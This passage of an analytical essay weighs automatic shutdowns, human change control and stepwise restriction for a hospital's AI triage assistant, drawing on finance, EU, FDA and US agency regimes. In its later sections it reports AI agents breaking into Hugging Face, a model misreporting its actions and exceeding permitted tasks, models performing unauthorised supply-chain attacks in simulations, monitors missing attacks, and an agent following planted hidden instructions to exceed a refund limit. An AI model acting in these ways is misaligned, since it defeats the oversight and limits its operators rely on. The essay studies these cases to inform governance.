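The argument fails, however, if the hospital can easily change the rule. If the IT manager can change the validity period to 60 days in a settings file on day 14, the assistant won't stop on day 15. People under pressure will keep to a rule only if changing it is harder than obeying it. The hospital could require an outside signature for any change, or let a longer validity period take effect only 30 days after someone approves it. With that delay, a change made on day 14 can't prevent the stop on day 15, but the hospital can still correct a period that was too short from the start.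 Waivers need similar limits, because a medical director who can sign a new one every Monday can keep the assistant running indefinitely.

A delay also locks in mistakes. The people who chose 14 days may not have imagined a nine-day server failure in the middle of flu season. To accept the commitment argument, the hospital has to believe that its managers would wrongly let the assistant run more often than the rule would wrongly stop it.

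### When harm outruns a meeting

At some companies, harm builds up faster than people can meet to decide how to respond. On 1 August 2012, a 45-minute software failure cost Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains how the failure happened.

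Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of a system that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that told the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When 212 customer orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending new orders to fill them long after they were full. It sent millions of orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades.

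Several people at Knight could have noticed the error in time. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, ran late when trading was heavy, and wasn't connected to the order system, so it couldn't stop the orders. The orders continued while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too.

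The argument from speed holds only if harm grows faster than people can respond, software can detect the problem in time, and stopping abruptly is safer than letting the system run while people investigate. Knight's failure meets all three conditions fairly well. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the failure. The $2 million limit was already written down, and software could have checked the account against it continuously. Knight had an automatic shutdown like this for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the system that failed.

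A US rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC (2013) called the Knight case its first enforcement action under that rule, and Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The case also supports human checks alongside automatic stops. According to the SEC's order, a simple second check of the installation, which people would have done, could have prevented the whole episode.

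OpenAI has moved partway towards automatic stops. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At the time, staff had to decide to stop activity after an alarm. Under OpenAI's new procedure, it stops unless someone can explain the alarm away within 30 minutes, which moves the burden of proof in the direction *Affirmative safety* recommends.

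A person still has to do the pausing, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards responses that vary with the seriousness of the problem, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for that last step than it may seem. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that hindsight estimate is right, a person with 30 minutes to decide could easily have paused the agents in time. The failure in June was the decision to let them continue. At Knight, by contrast, losses at the average rate would have reached about $300 million within a 30-minute limit. How long people can have to decide depends on how fast the system does damage.

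A fast stop also helps little if the monitor misses the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials.

Speed is hardly a reason to stop the hospital's assistant automatically over a missed test. The assistant doesn't become more dangerous when the deadline passes at midnight on day 14, and the staff have had plenty of time to meet since the warning on day 10. A two-week schedule wouldn't have prevented Knight's failure either, because the failure came five days after Knight began installing the new code on 27 July.

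A good reason to stop a system based on live signals, which are measurements taken while it works, is that they can reveal a problem quickly. Suppose the assistant normally marks about 24 of each day's 300 messages as urgent, and one day it marks none of the first 150. That would almost never happen by chance. Software could stop the assistant that afternoon and send the messages to the nurses, even if it had passed all ten checks the day before.

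### A certificate for a system that keeps changing

A central claim of *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots in places such as care homes, is that evidence loses its value with age. *Affirmative safety* leaves this out. Eide and Holt call it the "static certification problem". Most certificates describe a product at the time of its assessment, which is good enough if the product doesn't change afterwards. But a robot that learns on the job or receives remote updates may be a substantially different system 90 days later. A system can even change between its tests and its release. Alaga and Schuett point out that outside evaluators examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released.

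Eide and Holt therefore separate what a robot can do from what it has permission to do. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. To deliver meals in a care home with only limited supervision, for example, a robot would first have to:

- work under supervision for at least 400 hours;
- need human intervention no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours;
- follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time when something goes wrong;
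- have no unresolved injury or near miss on its record.

The system would then have to keep meeting set conditions. If it failed one, its permission would be suspended and its level of autonomy would drop by one step, both without a human decision. A minor injury or near miss would also trigger automatic suspension, and a serious injury would trigger automatic withdrawal of the permission.

The proposal is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, from a company that is developing its own certification schemes. Eide and Holt say they haven't validated their thresholds, which do look loose. A rate of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions happen independently, a robot that needs help four times that often would still meet the condition about 9% of the time.

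The conditions also depend on someone keeping the records. A care home that stopped logging interventions would appear to have a robot that never needed any. Unless the scheme treats a missing log as a failed condition, the robot would again keep running because of neglect.

Some invented figures show how far the hospital can rely on the argument from change. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance of an important change that nobody notices, such as a shift in how patients write. The table gives the chance that a pass from day 0 still applies to the assistant in use.

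| Time since the pass | Chance that nothing important has changed |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 98% |
| 60 days | 92% |
| 1 year | 59% |
| 2 years | 35% |

These figures suggest that a certificate issued once and never renewed soon becomes a poor guide. But they don't justify choosing 14 days over 20, and a hospital whose assistant changed less could reasonably use a longer period.

Eide and Holt handle the changes they can foresee by limiting a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. A robot that stays fixed, or changes only through approved updates, may reach a higher level of autonomy than one that learns on site. A robot that learns from a whole fleet is held to a lower level still, unless each site approves what it has learned. The hospital's hash check already detects a new prompt, so the hospital needs the expiry date mainly for changes it can't see, such as those a vendor makes without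 telling its customers.

But the hospital stops the assistant suddenly, even though the pass loses value gradually. On the same figures, the chance that the pass still describes the assistant is 98.0% on day 14 and 97.9% on day 15. That difference is too small to justify, by itself, going from full service to none overnight. Eide and Holt's robot would lose one level of autonomy for failing a condition, and might still be able to deliver the meals with someone watching it.

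## The case for leaving the decision to people: change control and audit

On day 15, the medical director may know that the test server broke down on Thursday, that the repair is due tomorrow, that two nurses are off sick and that nobody has changed the assistant's prompt for a month. The enforcement point uses none of this, because its rule only compares two dates. People who would leave the decision to the director can accept that evidence gets old and that someone must respond when it does. But they want the tests to inform a person who is accountable for the outcome, because that person can consider facts that nobody thought to write into the rule.

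Many organisations already manage important software in roughly this way. For it to work on day 15, the procedure has to alert the director to the missing test, and someone has to check later what the director did about it.

### One change, from request to audit

Suppose the nurse manager wants to add a line to the prompt for the flu season, telling the assistant to treat fever with breathlessness as urgent. Under change control, the hospital would handle it like this:

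1. The nurse manager writes a change request that describes the new line, the reason for it and the clinics it affects.
2. The IT team rates the risk. Correcting a spelling mistake on a menu is low risk, while anything that alters how the assistant ranks messages is high risk. The rating determines how much testing the change needs and who may approve it.
3. Someone runs the ten checks on a copy of the assistant that has the new line, adds some test messages about flu, and attaches the results to the request.
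4. The medical director, who didn't write the change, reads the request and the results. The director can approve the change, reject it or attach conditions.
5. The IT team releases the change at an agreed time, perhaps to one clinic first.
6. The team keeps the old prompt ready and has already written down what would make it go back, such as nurses correcting more than 5% of the rankings.
7. Every three months, the director reviews how the assistant is performing and whether the earlier test evidence still applies.
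8. Once a year, an auditor from outside the team compares the changes in the log with the approved requests.

Change control usually allows two shortcuts. Routine changes, such as adding a login for a new nurse, are approved in advance. In an emergency, the team can make a repair first and finish the paperwork within a day or two.

A change triggers the first six steps, but nobody has changed anything on day 15, so the missing test might go unnoticed until the next quarterly review. The hospital can fix this without an automatic stop by having its software open a request whenever a test is overdue. The director would then have to sign a decision to continue or stop, with reasons, by the end of the day. If the director ignored the request, the assistant would keep running, but the log would record that the director had not responded.

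How much the log deters staff from skipping approval depends on the audit. Suppose the hospital made 200 changes last year and the auditor examines 20 of them at random. If staff skipped approval for ten changes, the auditor has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. If they skipped it only once, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch repeated violations than a single one. Software could compare every configuration hash in the log with the approved requests, which would reveal each unapproved change to the prompt. Even so, the auditor might not find a change until months later, after the assistant had sorted thousands of messages using the changed prompt.

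### What the director can weigh

A missed test can call for different decisions depending on why it was missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty assistant would rank 6 of each day's 24 urgent messages as routine, so that a nurse reads them too late. If a server failure caused the missed test, the chance of a fault is still 2%, as calculated earlier, and the expected number of urgent messages read too late is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 a day. If the staff may have been avoiding the test, the chance is 6% and the expected number is 0.36 a day.

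Suppose that without the assistant, the nurses would each day reach an average of 0.2 urgent messages too late when they are all at work, and 2 when two of them are off sick. With everyone at work, the director should let the assistant run if the server is to blame and stop it if people have been avoiding the test. With two nurses off sick, the director should let it run in both cases. The 14-day rule would stop the assistant in all four cases.

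The hospital could write a longer rule that included staffing. But next month the unusual fact might be a heatwave, or a strike at the clinic that normally takes the overflow. Defenders of human judgement need only claim that nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance, not that the director calculates better than software.

The weak point is the 6%, because the director has to judge whether the server really explains the missed run while under the same pressure to carry on that worries people who want the decision made in advance. Change control is meant to deal with this by giving the decision to someone independent of the team that runs the system. How well that works depends on how independent the person is and whether they have the authority to say no.

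### Bank models and the end of the yearly review

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that kind of independence as part of what it calls "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. The models are mostly statistical ones, such as those a bank might use to estimate how many borrowers will default.

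The guidance, SR 26-2, came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. Under SR 26-2, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits are. An urgent business need can justify using the model sooner, but the bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider extra controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This resembles a conditional waiver, but it has no expiry date.

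After that, the bank monitors the model. If performance differs noticeably from what the bank expected, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Internal audit examines whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but it doesn't repeat the validation. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't hand over the code, so the bank still has to compare the model's output with what happens. The hospital is in that position with the vendor of its assistant.

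The older guidance came closer to setting a test schedule. It recommended reviewing each model at least once a year, according to a passage quoted in ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*. SR 26-2 sets no interval, so the frequency of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical constraints. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that banks revise any policies built around fixed validation cycles. It reports that industry feedback and comments from one of the regulators indicated that banks, especially small ones, were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators had intended.

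People who distrust fixed schedules can point out that regulators with fifteen years of experience dropped a yearly one. But neither the Federal Reserve nor the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, gives figures on how many faulty models the yearly reviews caught. Both cite supervisory experience and feedback from the industry, which pays for the reviews.

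SR 26-2 is also a weak template for governing the hospital's assistant. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a generative assistant to sort customers' complaints would have to rely on its general risk management. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

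### European certificates that expire

Under the EU's AI Act, some approvals do expire. For some high-risk systems, the provider needs a certificate from a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved for this work. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to four years for AI in sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex. The notified body can extend a certificate after a new assessment, each time for no longer than the same maximum.

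This is the same basic idea as the hospital's pass, but four years is about a hundred times as long as 14 days. Nothing in the article would switch off a system in use when its certificate expires.

When a system fails, people decide what to do. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it has to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body's response must be proportionate, it has to give reasons, and there must be a way to appeal. For the hospital, that would mean giving the vendor a week to fix the ranking of chest-pain messages and perhaps restricting the assistant in the meantime.

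Most systems on the Act's list never get a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, and notified bodies are involved only in biometrics, such as face recognition. The list includes systems for the emergency triage of patients. If the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk only because it triaged emergency patients, its provider would assess it without a notified body and there would be no certificate to expire. If the assistant were also a medical device, the procedure for medical devices would apply, under a clause in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

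### When a change counts

Between certificates, the Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". The amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change made after the system's release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

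The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The nurse manager's line about flu would probably not count, unless it made the assistant less accurate for other patients. Connecting the assistant to the appointment book might well count, because it would add to the purpose the provider had it assessed for.

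Someone has to make that judgement for every change, whereas the hospital's hash check treats all changes alike. The European rule might therefore let a damaging change through if the provider wrongly considered it minor. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release also don't count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

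The EU's rule for when a certificate ends is already in effect, but the requirements that the certificate is supposed to confirm don't apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the article on certificates took effect. The July amendments didn't postpone that article or the rule on substantial modification, but they did postpone the requirements that a system has to meet. Those will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late.

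Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An older assistant in a private hospital could therefore run for years without an assessment under the Act if nobody redesigned it. Unlike a lapse rule, this exemption ties assessment to design changes rather than to a system's age, which gives the vendor a reason to put off improvements.

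Medical device certificates, which currently last five years at most, may soon lose their expiry date too. According to a UK government memorandum, a European Commission proposal would generally remove the time limit, although a notified body could still set one if it had good grounds. Periodic reviews and audits would continue. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes the result as a certificate that stays valid unless someone makes a reasoned decision to limit, suspend or withdraw it.

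The EU's repeated delays in bringing in the current device rules help to explain the proposal. *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the EU extended the deadlines to avoid device shortages and to give manufacturers and notified bodies time to catch up. A deadline that would take needed products away from patients is hard to enforce, so the people who set it will probably move it.

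### An official who accepts the risk

Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official has to sign an authorisation to operate, which makes that person's responsibility unusually explicit. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), staff choose and install security and privacy controls, an assessor tests them, and the official receives the results along with a list of known weaknesses and a plan for fixing them. Staff can prepare all the documents, but only the official may decide whether to accept the remaining risk on behalf of the agency or refuse permission.

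The authorisation can have a termination date. If the agency monitors the system well enough, the official can replace the date with an "ongoing authorisation" and review the risk at intervals. Significant changes can also lead to a new decision. A new official has to review the existing authorisation and sign a new one if the risk is acceptable.

That last requirement deals with part of the neglect problem. If the hospital adopted it, a new medical director couldn't take over the assistant without reading its test record and then signing. But somebody has to enforce the requirement. When an authorisation expires, the agency loses permission to run the system, but a person still has to turn it off or renew the authorisation. Another limitation is that the procedure concerns security and privacy, so an authorised assistant could still rank chest pain below a prescription request. A separate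 federal memorandum on AI, M-25-21, sets its own deadline for systems that don't comply.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines human judgement with preset thresholds. A manufacturer that asks the FDA to clear or approve a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

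- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the criteria that each new version must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

FDA staff review the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails any of the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

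If the hospital's assistant were a device of this kind, its vendor might plan to retrain it every three months on recent messages. The vendor could release a new version only if that version found at least 95% of the urgent messages in a test set and did no worse on children's messages than on adults'. People would have debated the 95% threshold during the review, and after that a failing test result would be enough to block a release.

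The plan is therefore a deployment gate with thresholds that people approved in advance. It shows that people can use their judgement to set rules that are then applied automatically. But it doesn't help on day 15 if the vendor skips a retraining. The current version stays in use, because the plan controls new versions and sets no expiry date for the old one.

### The regimes beside the automatic stop

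| Arrangement | What triggers a review | Who decides | What follows a missed review | How exceptions work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop in the hospital | A date, a failed test or a new configuration | Nobody on the day; people set the rule earlier | The assistant stops when its pass expires | A signed waiver with an end date |
| Change control in the hospital | A change request or the quarterly review | The medical director | The assistant keeps running; an auditor may notice | An emergency route, with paperwork afterwards |
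| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | First use, changes, or signs of poor performance | The bank | There is no fixed date to miss | Early use with extra controls |
| EU AI Act certificate | Expiry after four or five years at most, a substantial modification, or a finding of non-compliance | A notified body; for most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and there is no certificate | The certificate ends, with no mechanism to stop a running system | Time to correct a fault; planned changes in learning systems |
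| US authorisation to operate | A termination date, a significant change or a new official | A senior official | Permission ends, and someone has to act on it | Accepting known weaknesses, with a plan to fix them |
| FDA change control plan | A proposed change to the device | FDA staff approve the plan; its criteria then govern releases | The current version stays in use | A change outside the plan may need a new submission |

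Conventional practice already includes expiry dates, but they end a certificate or a permission and leave the machine running. Adding an enforcement point would change what happens when a document expires. Many organisations have used expiry dates for years, so they wouldn't have to accept a new idea. An automatic stop also isn't the only strict response to a missed test, since a rule at US nuclear plants gives operators extra time to carry out the test.

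Banks, federal agencies and possibly European device makers have all gained ways to replace a fixed date with continuous monitoring, which counts in favour of human judgement. Fixed dates were evidently a burden, but partly because of the work each review involved. Renewing a device certificate can require a great deal of work by the manufacturer and the notified body, while the hospital's ten checks are easy enough to run every week. A regulator could sensibly drop a five-year limit on certificates that are laborious to renew and still want a 14-day limit on a test that is easy to run.

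Continuous monitoring can also lapse, as it did in the care home that stopped logging interventions. An organisation that drops the fixed evaluation date therefore still needs a rule for what happens when evidence is missing.

### Heavier approval and failed releases

Change control is supposed to prevent bad changes, so it matters whether approval does that. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme now part of Google that surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses from four years of its surveys. They measured how often teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly teams restored service after a failure, and what share of changes made the service worse and needed a repair.

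They also asked who approved changes. Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams whose members reviewed each other's changes, or that had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no clear difference.

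DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 responses, reached a similar result. Organisations with heavy approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery, and the researchers again found no sign that more formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. A clear process seemed to help. Respondents who understood how a change got from submission to acceptance were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest group.

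Slow approval can do direct harm when the change is a repair. Suppose a fault makes the assistant misrank 6 urgent messages a day, and the hospital's change board meets every 30 days. A repair finished on a random day waits 15 days on average, during which the assistant misranks 90 urgent messages. An emergency route avoids most of that delay, but only if someone recognises the repair as an emergency.

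These findings have serious limits. Respondents chose to take part and reported their own teams' performance. The results are correlations, and cause could run the other way, since a company with many failed releases may respond by setting up a change board. Most respondents weren't running hospital triage systems, and a failed change in the surveys could be a shopping site that loaded slowly. A change board might not noticeably reduce the number of failures but still prevent a rare one that would injure a patient, and these surveys would probably not detect that.

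Later DORA reports suggest that the older results may not hold for teams that write software with AI. The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in the stability of software delivery. It suggested that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are riskier than small ones. The 2025 report found that AI adoption was now associated with faster delivery, but also still with instability. If teams make more changes and more of them cause problems, a review that once seemed unnecessary may become worthwhile, though reviewers would have to keep up with the volume.

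The surveys are evidence against approval by people far from the work, but not against testing or review by a second person who understands the change. The SEC thought a simple second check of that kind could have saved Knight Capital. For the hospital, the findings favour having a nurse and an engineer review a new prompt the same day over having a committee read forms once a month. They have little bearing on what to do when a test is overdue, because DORA asked about approving changes.

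### OpenAI withholds a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision was a judgement, and both sides of the debate can cite it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in those two respects.

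The results were mixed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes an improvement in what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. But a more persistent model can also push past a limit it should respect, and Jain said it was hard to find the right balance. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the new model did worse than the old one on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. OpenAI plans to investigate why the new model did worse.

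For people who trust human judgement, this case is close to ideal. Accountable staff used test results to weigh a gain in usefulness against a loss in honesty and control, and the company gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. A simple threshold might have missed the problem if the model still scored above a minimum that OpenAI had set for earlier models. The comparison with its predecessor and the combination of the two weaknesses seem to have mattered here.

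People who want automatic stops can reply that withholding a model is much easier than switching one off. A company can withhold a model by doing nothing, but on day 15 the hospital would have to act to stop its assistant, taking a service away from patients who already depend on it. Nobody yet relied on GPT-6.1 Astra for their daily work. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the decision to withhold it may reveal little about what the company would do under less scrutiny. In June, when far fewer people were watching, its staff had let those agents carry on despite a warning.

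The word "bar" also makes the case harder to classify. If OpenAI set a minimum score before running the tests, the decision was nearly a deployment gate, with a person announcing the result. If Jain's team saw the results and then decided they weren't good enough, the decision was entirely a human judgement. The press reports don't make clear which happened, and OpenAI's position that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off is consistent with both.

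OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, makes it harder to judge how consistent the company has been. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. In some tests, the model continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out such attacks in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

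A fixed rule against releasing any model that breaks its limits more often than its predecessor would have blocked GPT-6 Astra on those figures. That might have been a false stop. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. A person deciding on the release could weigh these considerations fairly or use them as excuses. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the two unnamed evaluations, both models' scores and the standard OpenAI applied to each. Change control is supposed to leave this kind of record for an auditor.

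## The case for restricting a system in steps instead of switching it off

An automatic stop takes the whole assistant out of service after any missed or failed test. The medical director could choose something milder, but would have to think of it under pressure on day 15. The middle position is that the hospital should prepare several responses in advance and match each one to what it has learned about the assistant. A run missed because the server was down gives the hospital almost no new reason to suspect a fault, whereas a failed check on children's messages gives it good reason to doubt how the assistant ranks those messages and less reason to doubt the rest of its work.

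### A ladder for the hospital's assistant

| Step | What leads to it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | No new pass by day 10 | Staff get an alert; the assistant works as before |
| Freeze updates | No new pass by day 12 | Nobody may change the prompt, add a tool or connect another clinic |
| Require human approval | No new pass by day 15, when the old one has expired | A nurse confirms every message that the assistant doesn't rank as urgent |
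| Remove a capability | A failed check that concerns one task | The assistant loses that task, such as moving appointments |
| Return to an earlier version | A failed check after an update | The last version with a current pass takes over |
| Stop | A failed chest-pain check with no earlier version to use, or no new pass by day 22 | Nurses read all messages in order of arrival |

When a test is missing, the hospital's response gets stricter over time, from a warning to a freeze on changes to the assistant, then required approval by nurses, then a stop. When the assistant fails a test, the hospital goes straight to the step that fits the fault. The freeze comes early because it causes little disruption and because each change to the assistant makes its last passing result less relevant.

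The approval step can do better than both running and stopping. For a case where the staff may have been avoiding the test, the last section's invented figures gave 0.36 urgent messages read too late each day if the assistant keeps running, and 0.2 if it stops with every nurse at work. If nurses check its rankings and catch 80% of the errors in time, the figure is:

0.36 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.07

If the nurses catch less than about 44%, stopping is better. Confirming the 276 messages that the assistant doesn't mark as urgent also takes them about an hour and a half a day, at 20 seconds each. Reading all 300 from scratch, at a minute each, would take five hours.

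So the hospital needs to know how many errors the nurses catch. A nurse who approves nearly all the messages within two seconds probably isn't reading them. Srivastava would not count a human reviewer as a safeguard until someone had planted errors at a realistic workload and counted how many the reviewer found. The hospital could do this by adding some wrongly ranked test messages to the nurses' queue.

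### R-BED's five decisions

R-BED, a preprint Srivastava published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed version of this position. Under R-BED, every review ends in one of five decisions, which the paper calls dispositions.

| Disposition | Meaning | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Run within the stated limits | The assistant sorts all messages |
| Restrict | Run only under explicit, temporary conditions | Nurses confirm its rankings for a week |
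| Escalate | Pass the decision to someone with more authority, and allow nothing new meanwhile | The IT team refers the missing test to the medical director |
| Remediate | Fix a known fault and have someone independent retest the system, without extending its use | The vendor repairs the ranking of children's messages |
| Stop | Suspend or retire the system or one of its capabilities | Nurses take over the queue |

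Deploy and Restrict are both dated permissions that need a named approver and an expiry date. Each important claim about the system, such as "The assistant ranks chest pain as urgent", also has a status of supported, refuted or unresolved. When the evidence for a claim expires, the claim becomes unresolved, and Srivastava insists that unresolved doesn't mean safe. If an unresolved claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, the system cannot stay on Deploy.

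On day 15, then, the assistant would need at least a Restrict. The approver would have to state its scope, how many messages or patients it may affect, which patients, and for how long. When the harm is severe, the approver must also name a safeguard outside the model that keeps the harm from reaching patients, and must have evidence that the safeguard works. Limiting the assistant to one clinic would fail this condition, because a patient with chest pain at that clinic would be in as much danger as before. Having nurses confirm the rankings might meet it, if they caught enough of the planted errors.

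The reason for requiring such a safeguard is clearer from the formula that Srivastava uses for expected loss:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm

Retraining the model might reduce the chance of a failure. A restriction can leave the model as it is and reduce the chance that a failure causes harm. In an invented comparison, an agent without a safeguard fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of those failures cause harm, and the average harm costs 60 units:

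0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92

With an independent limit on what the agent can do, only 1% of failures cause harm:

0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028

The expected loss falls by a factor of almost 70, although the agent fails as often as before. The average harm rises to 70 because the failures that get past the limit tend to be larger.

Srivastava multiplies three chances for a safeguard that works by catching failures: that someone detects the failure, that they respond in time, and that the response contains it. The paper's invented ranges for these multiply to between 25% and 58%. The nurses' break-even point of 44% lies inside that range, so the hospital can't assume that their approval is better than a stop.

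R-BED also limits how long a permission can last. Each way a system could cause harm goes into one of four tiers, according to how bad the harm would be, how many people it could reach, how well the safeguards work, how current the evidence is, and whether anyone would notice in time. Permissions last at most 90 days in the strictest tier, 180 in the next and 365 in the other two. In the strictest tier, software checks for warning signs daily, people review them weekly, and someone retests the safeguards monthly. Srivastava offers all of these as illustrative defaults and says each organisation should set and justify its own.

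A missed heart attack is severe enough that the assistant could never get a permission lasting more than 180 days. Out-of-date evidence would put it in the 90-day tier. But a permission can't remain valid longer than the evidence it depends on, so if the test results expire after 14 days, the permission does too. The 90-day limit matters for permissions that depend on evidence that stays valid longer, such as a yearly security assessment.

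Under R-BED, a person makes the decision on the day. The register of evidence shows that someone has to review the permission but doesn't restrict the system. To make the step from Deploy to Restrict automatic, the hospital would have to connect the register to the kind of enforcement point described earlier.

### The refund agent gets a new model

Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-support agent that answers questions about company policy and can start a refund up to a limit, after a person approves it. Testers planted notes containing hidden instructions among the documents the agent reads. In 3 of 20 cases, the agent tried to issue a refund above the limit. The company then added a server check that blocks such refunds whatever the model does, and none got through in 60 forced attempts.

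The decision was still not Deploy, because the company had an absolute ban on unauthorised refunds and no evidence yet from real use that the ban held. The decision was Restrict, with the agent handling 5% of customers' requests for 30 days and human approval still in place. The server checks prevent the harm, and the 5% cap limits the scale of any problem.

Now the agent's model changes. Under R-BED, the effect on each piece of evidence depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on the part that changed:

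| Reliance on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

For evidence marked "review", a person confirms that it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a set deadline, but it can't justify a new one. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim.

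A major model change affects the agent's four pieces of evidence differently:

- The test showing that the server blocks excessive refunds becomes invalid, so the claim it supported is unresolved again.
- The test showing that customers can see only their own accounts needs a rerun by a deadline.
- A person reviews the result of a monitoring drill.
- A drill that measured how quickly staff detect a problem stays valid, because it doesn't depend on the model.

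The company's approver must then review the permission. A sensible decision would be to let the agent keep answering policy questions but block it from starting refunds until the company has repeated the forced attempts.

In this example, the pilot's terms list a new model version among the events that invalidate the permission, so even a minor update would require a new authorisation. The method would only reduce the number of tests the company has to repeat before granting one.

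The result also depends heavily on the choice of labels. The server check is supposed to work whatever the model does, so one could argue that a new model is only "relevant" to the evidence for the check. With that label, the evidence would need a retest by a deadline instead of becoming invalid, and the refunds could continue in the meantime. Srivastava says the labels in the example are assumptions, reconstructed to reproduce the published result. In a real company, the people who choose the labels might also want the refunds to continue.

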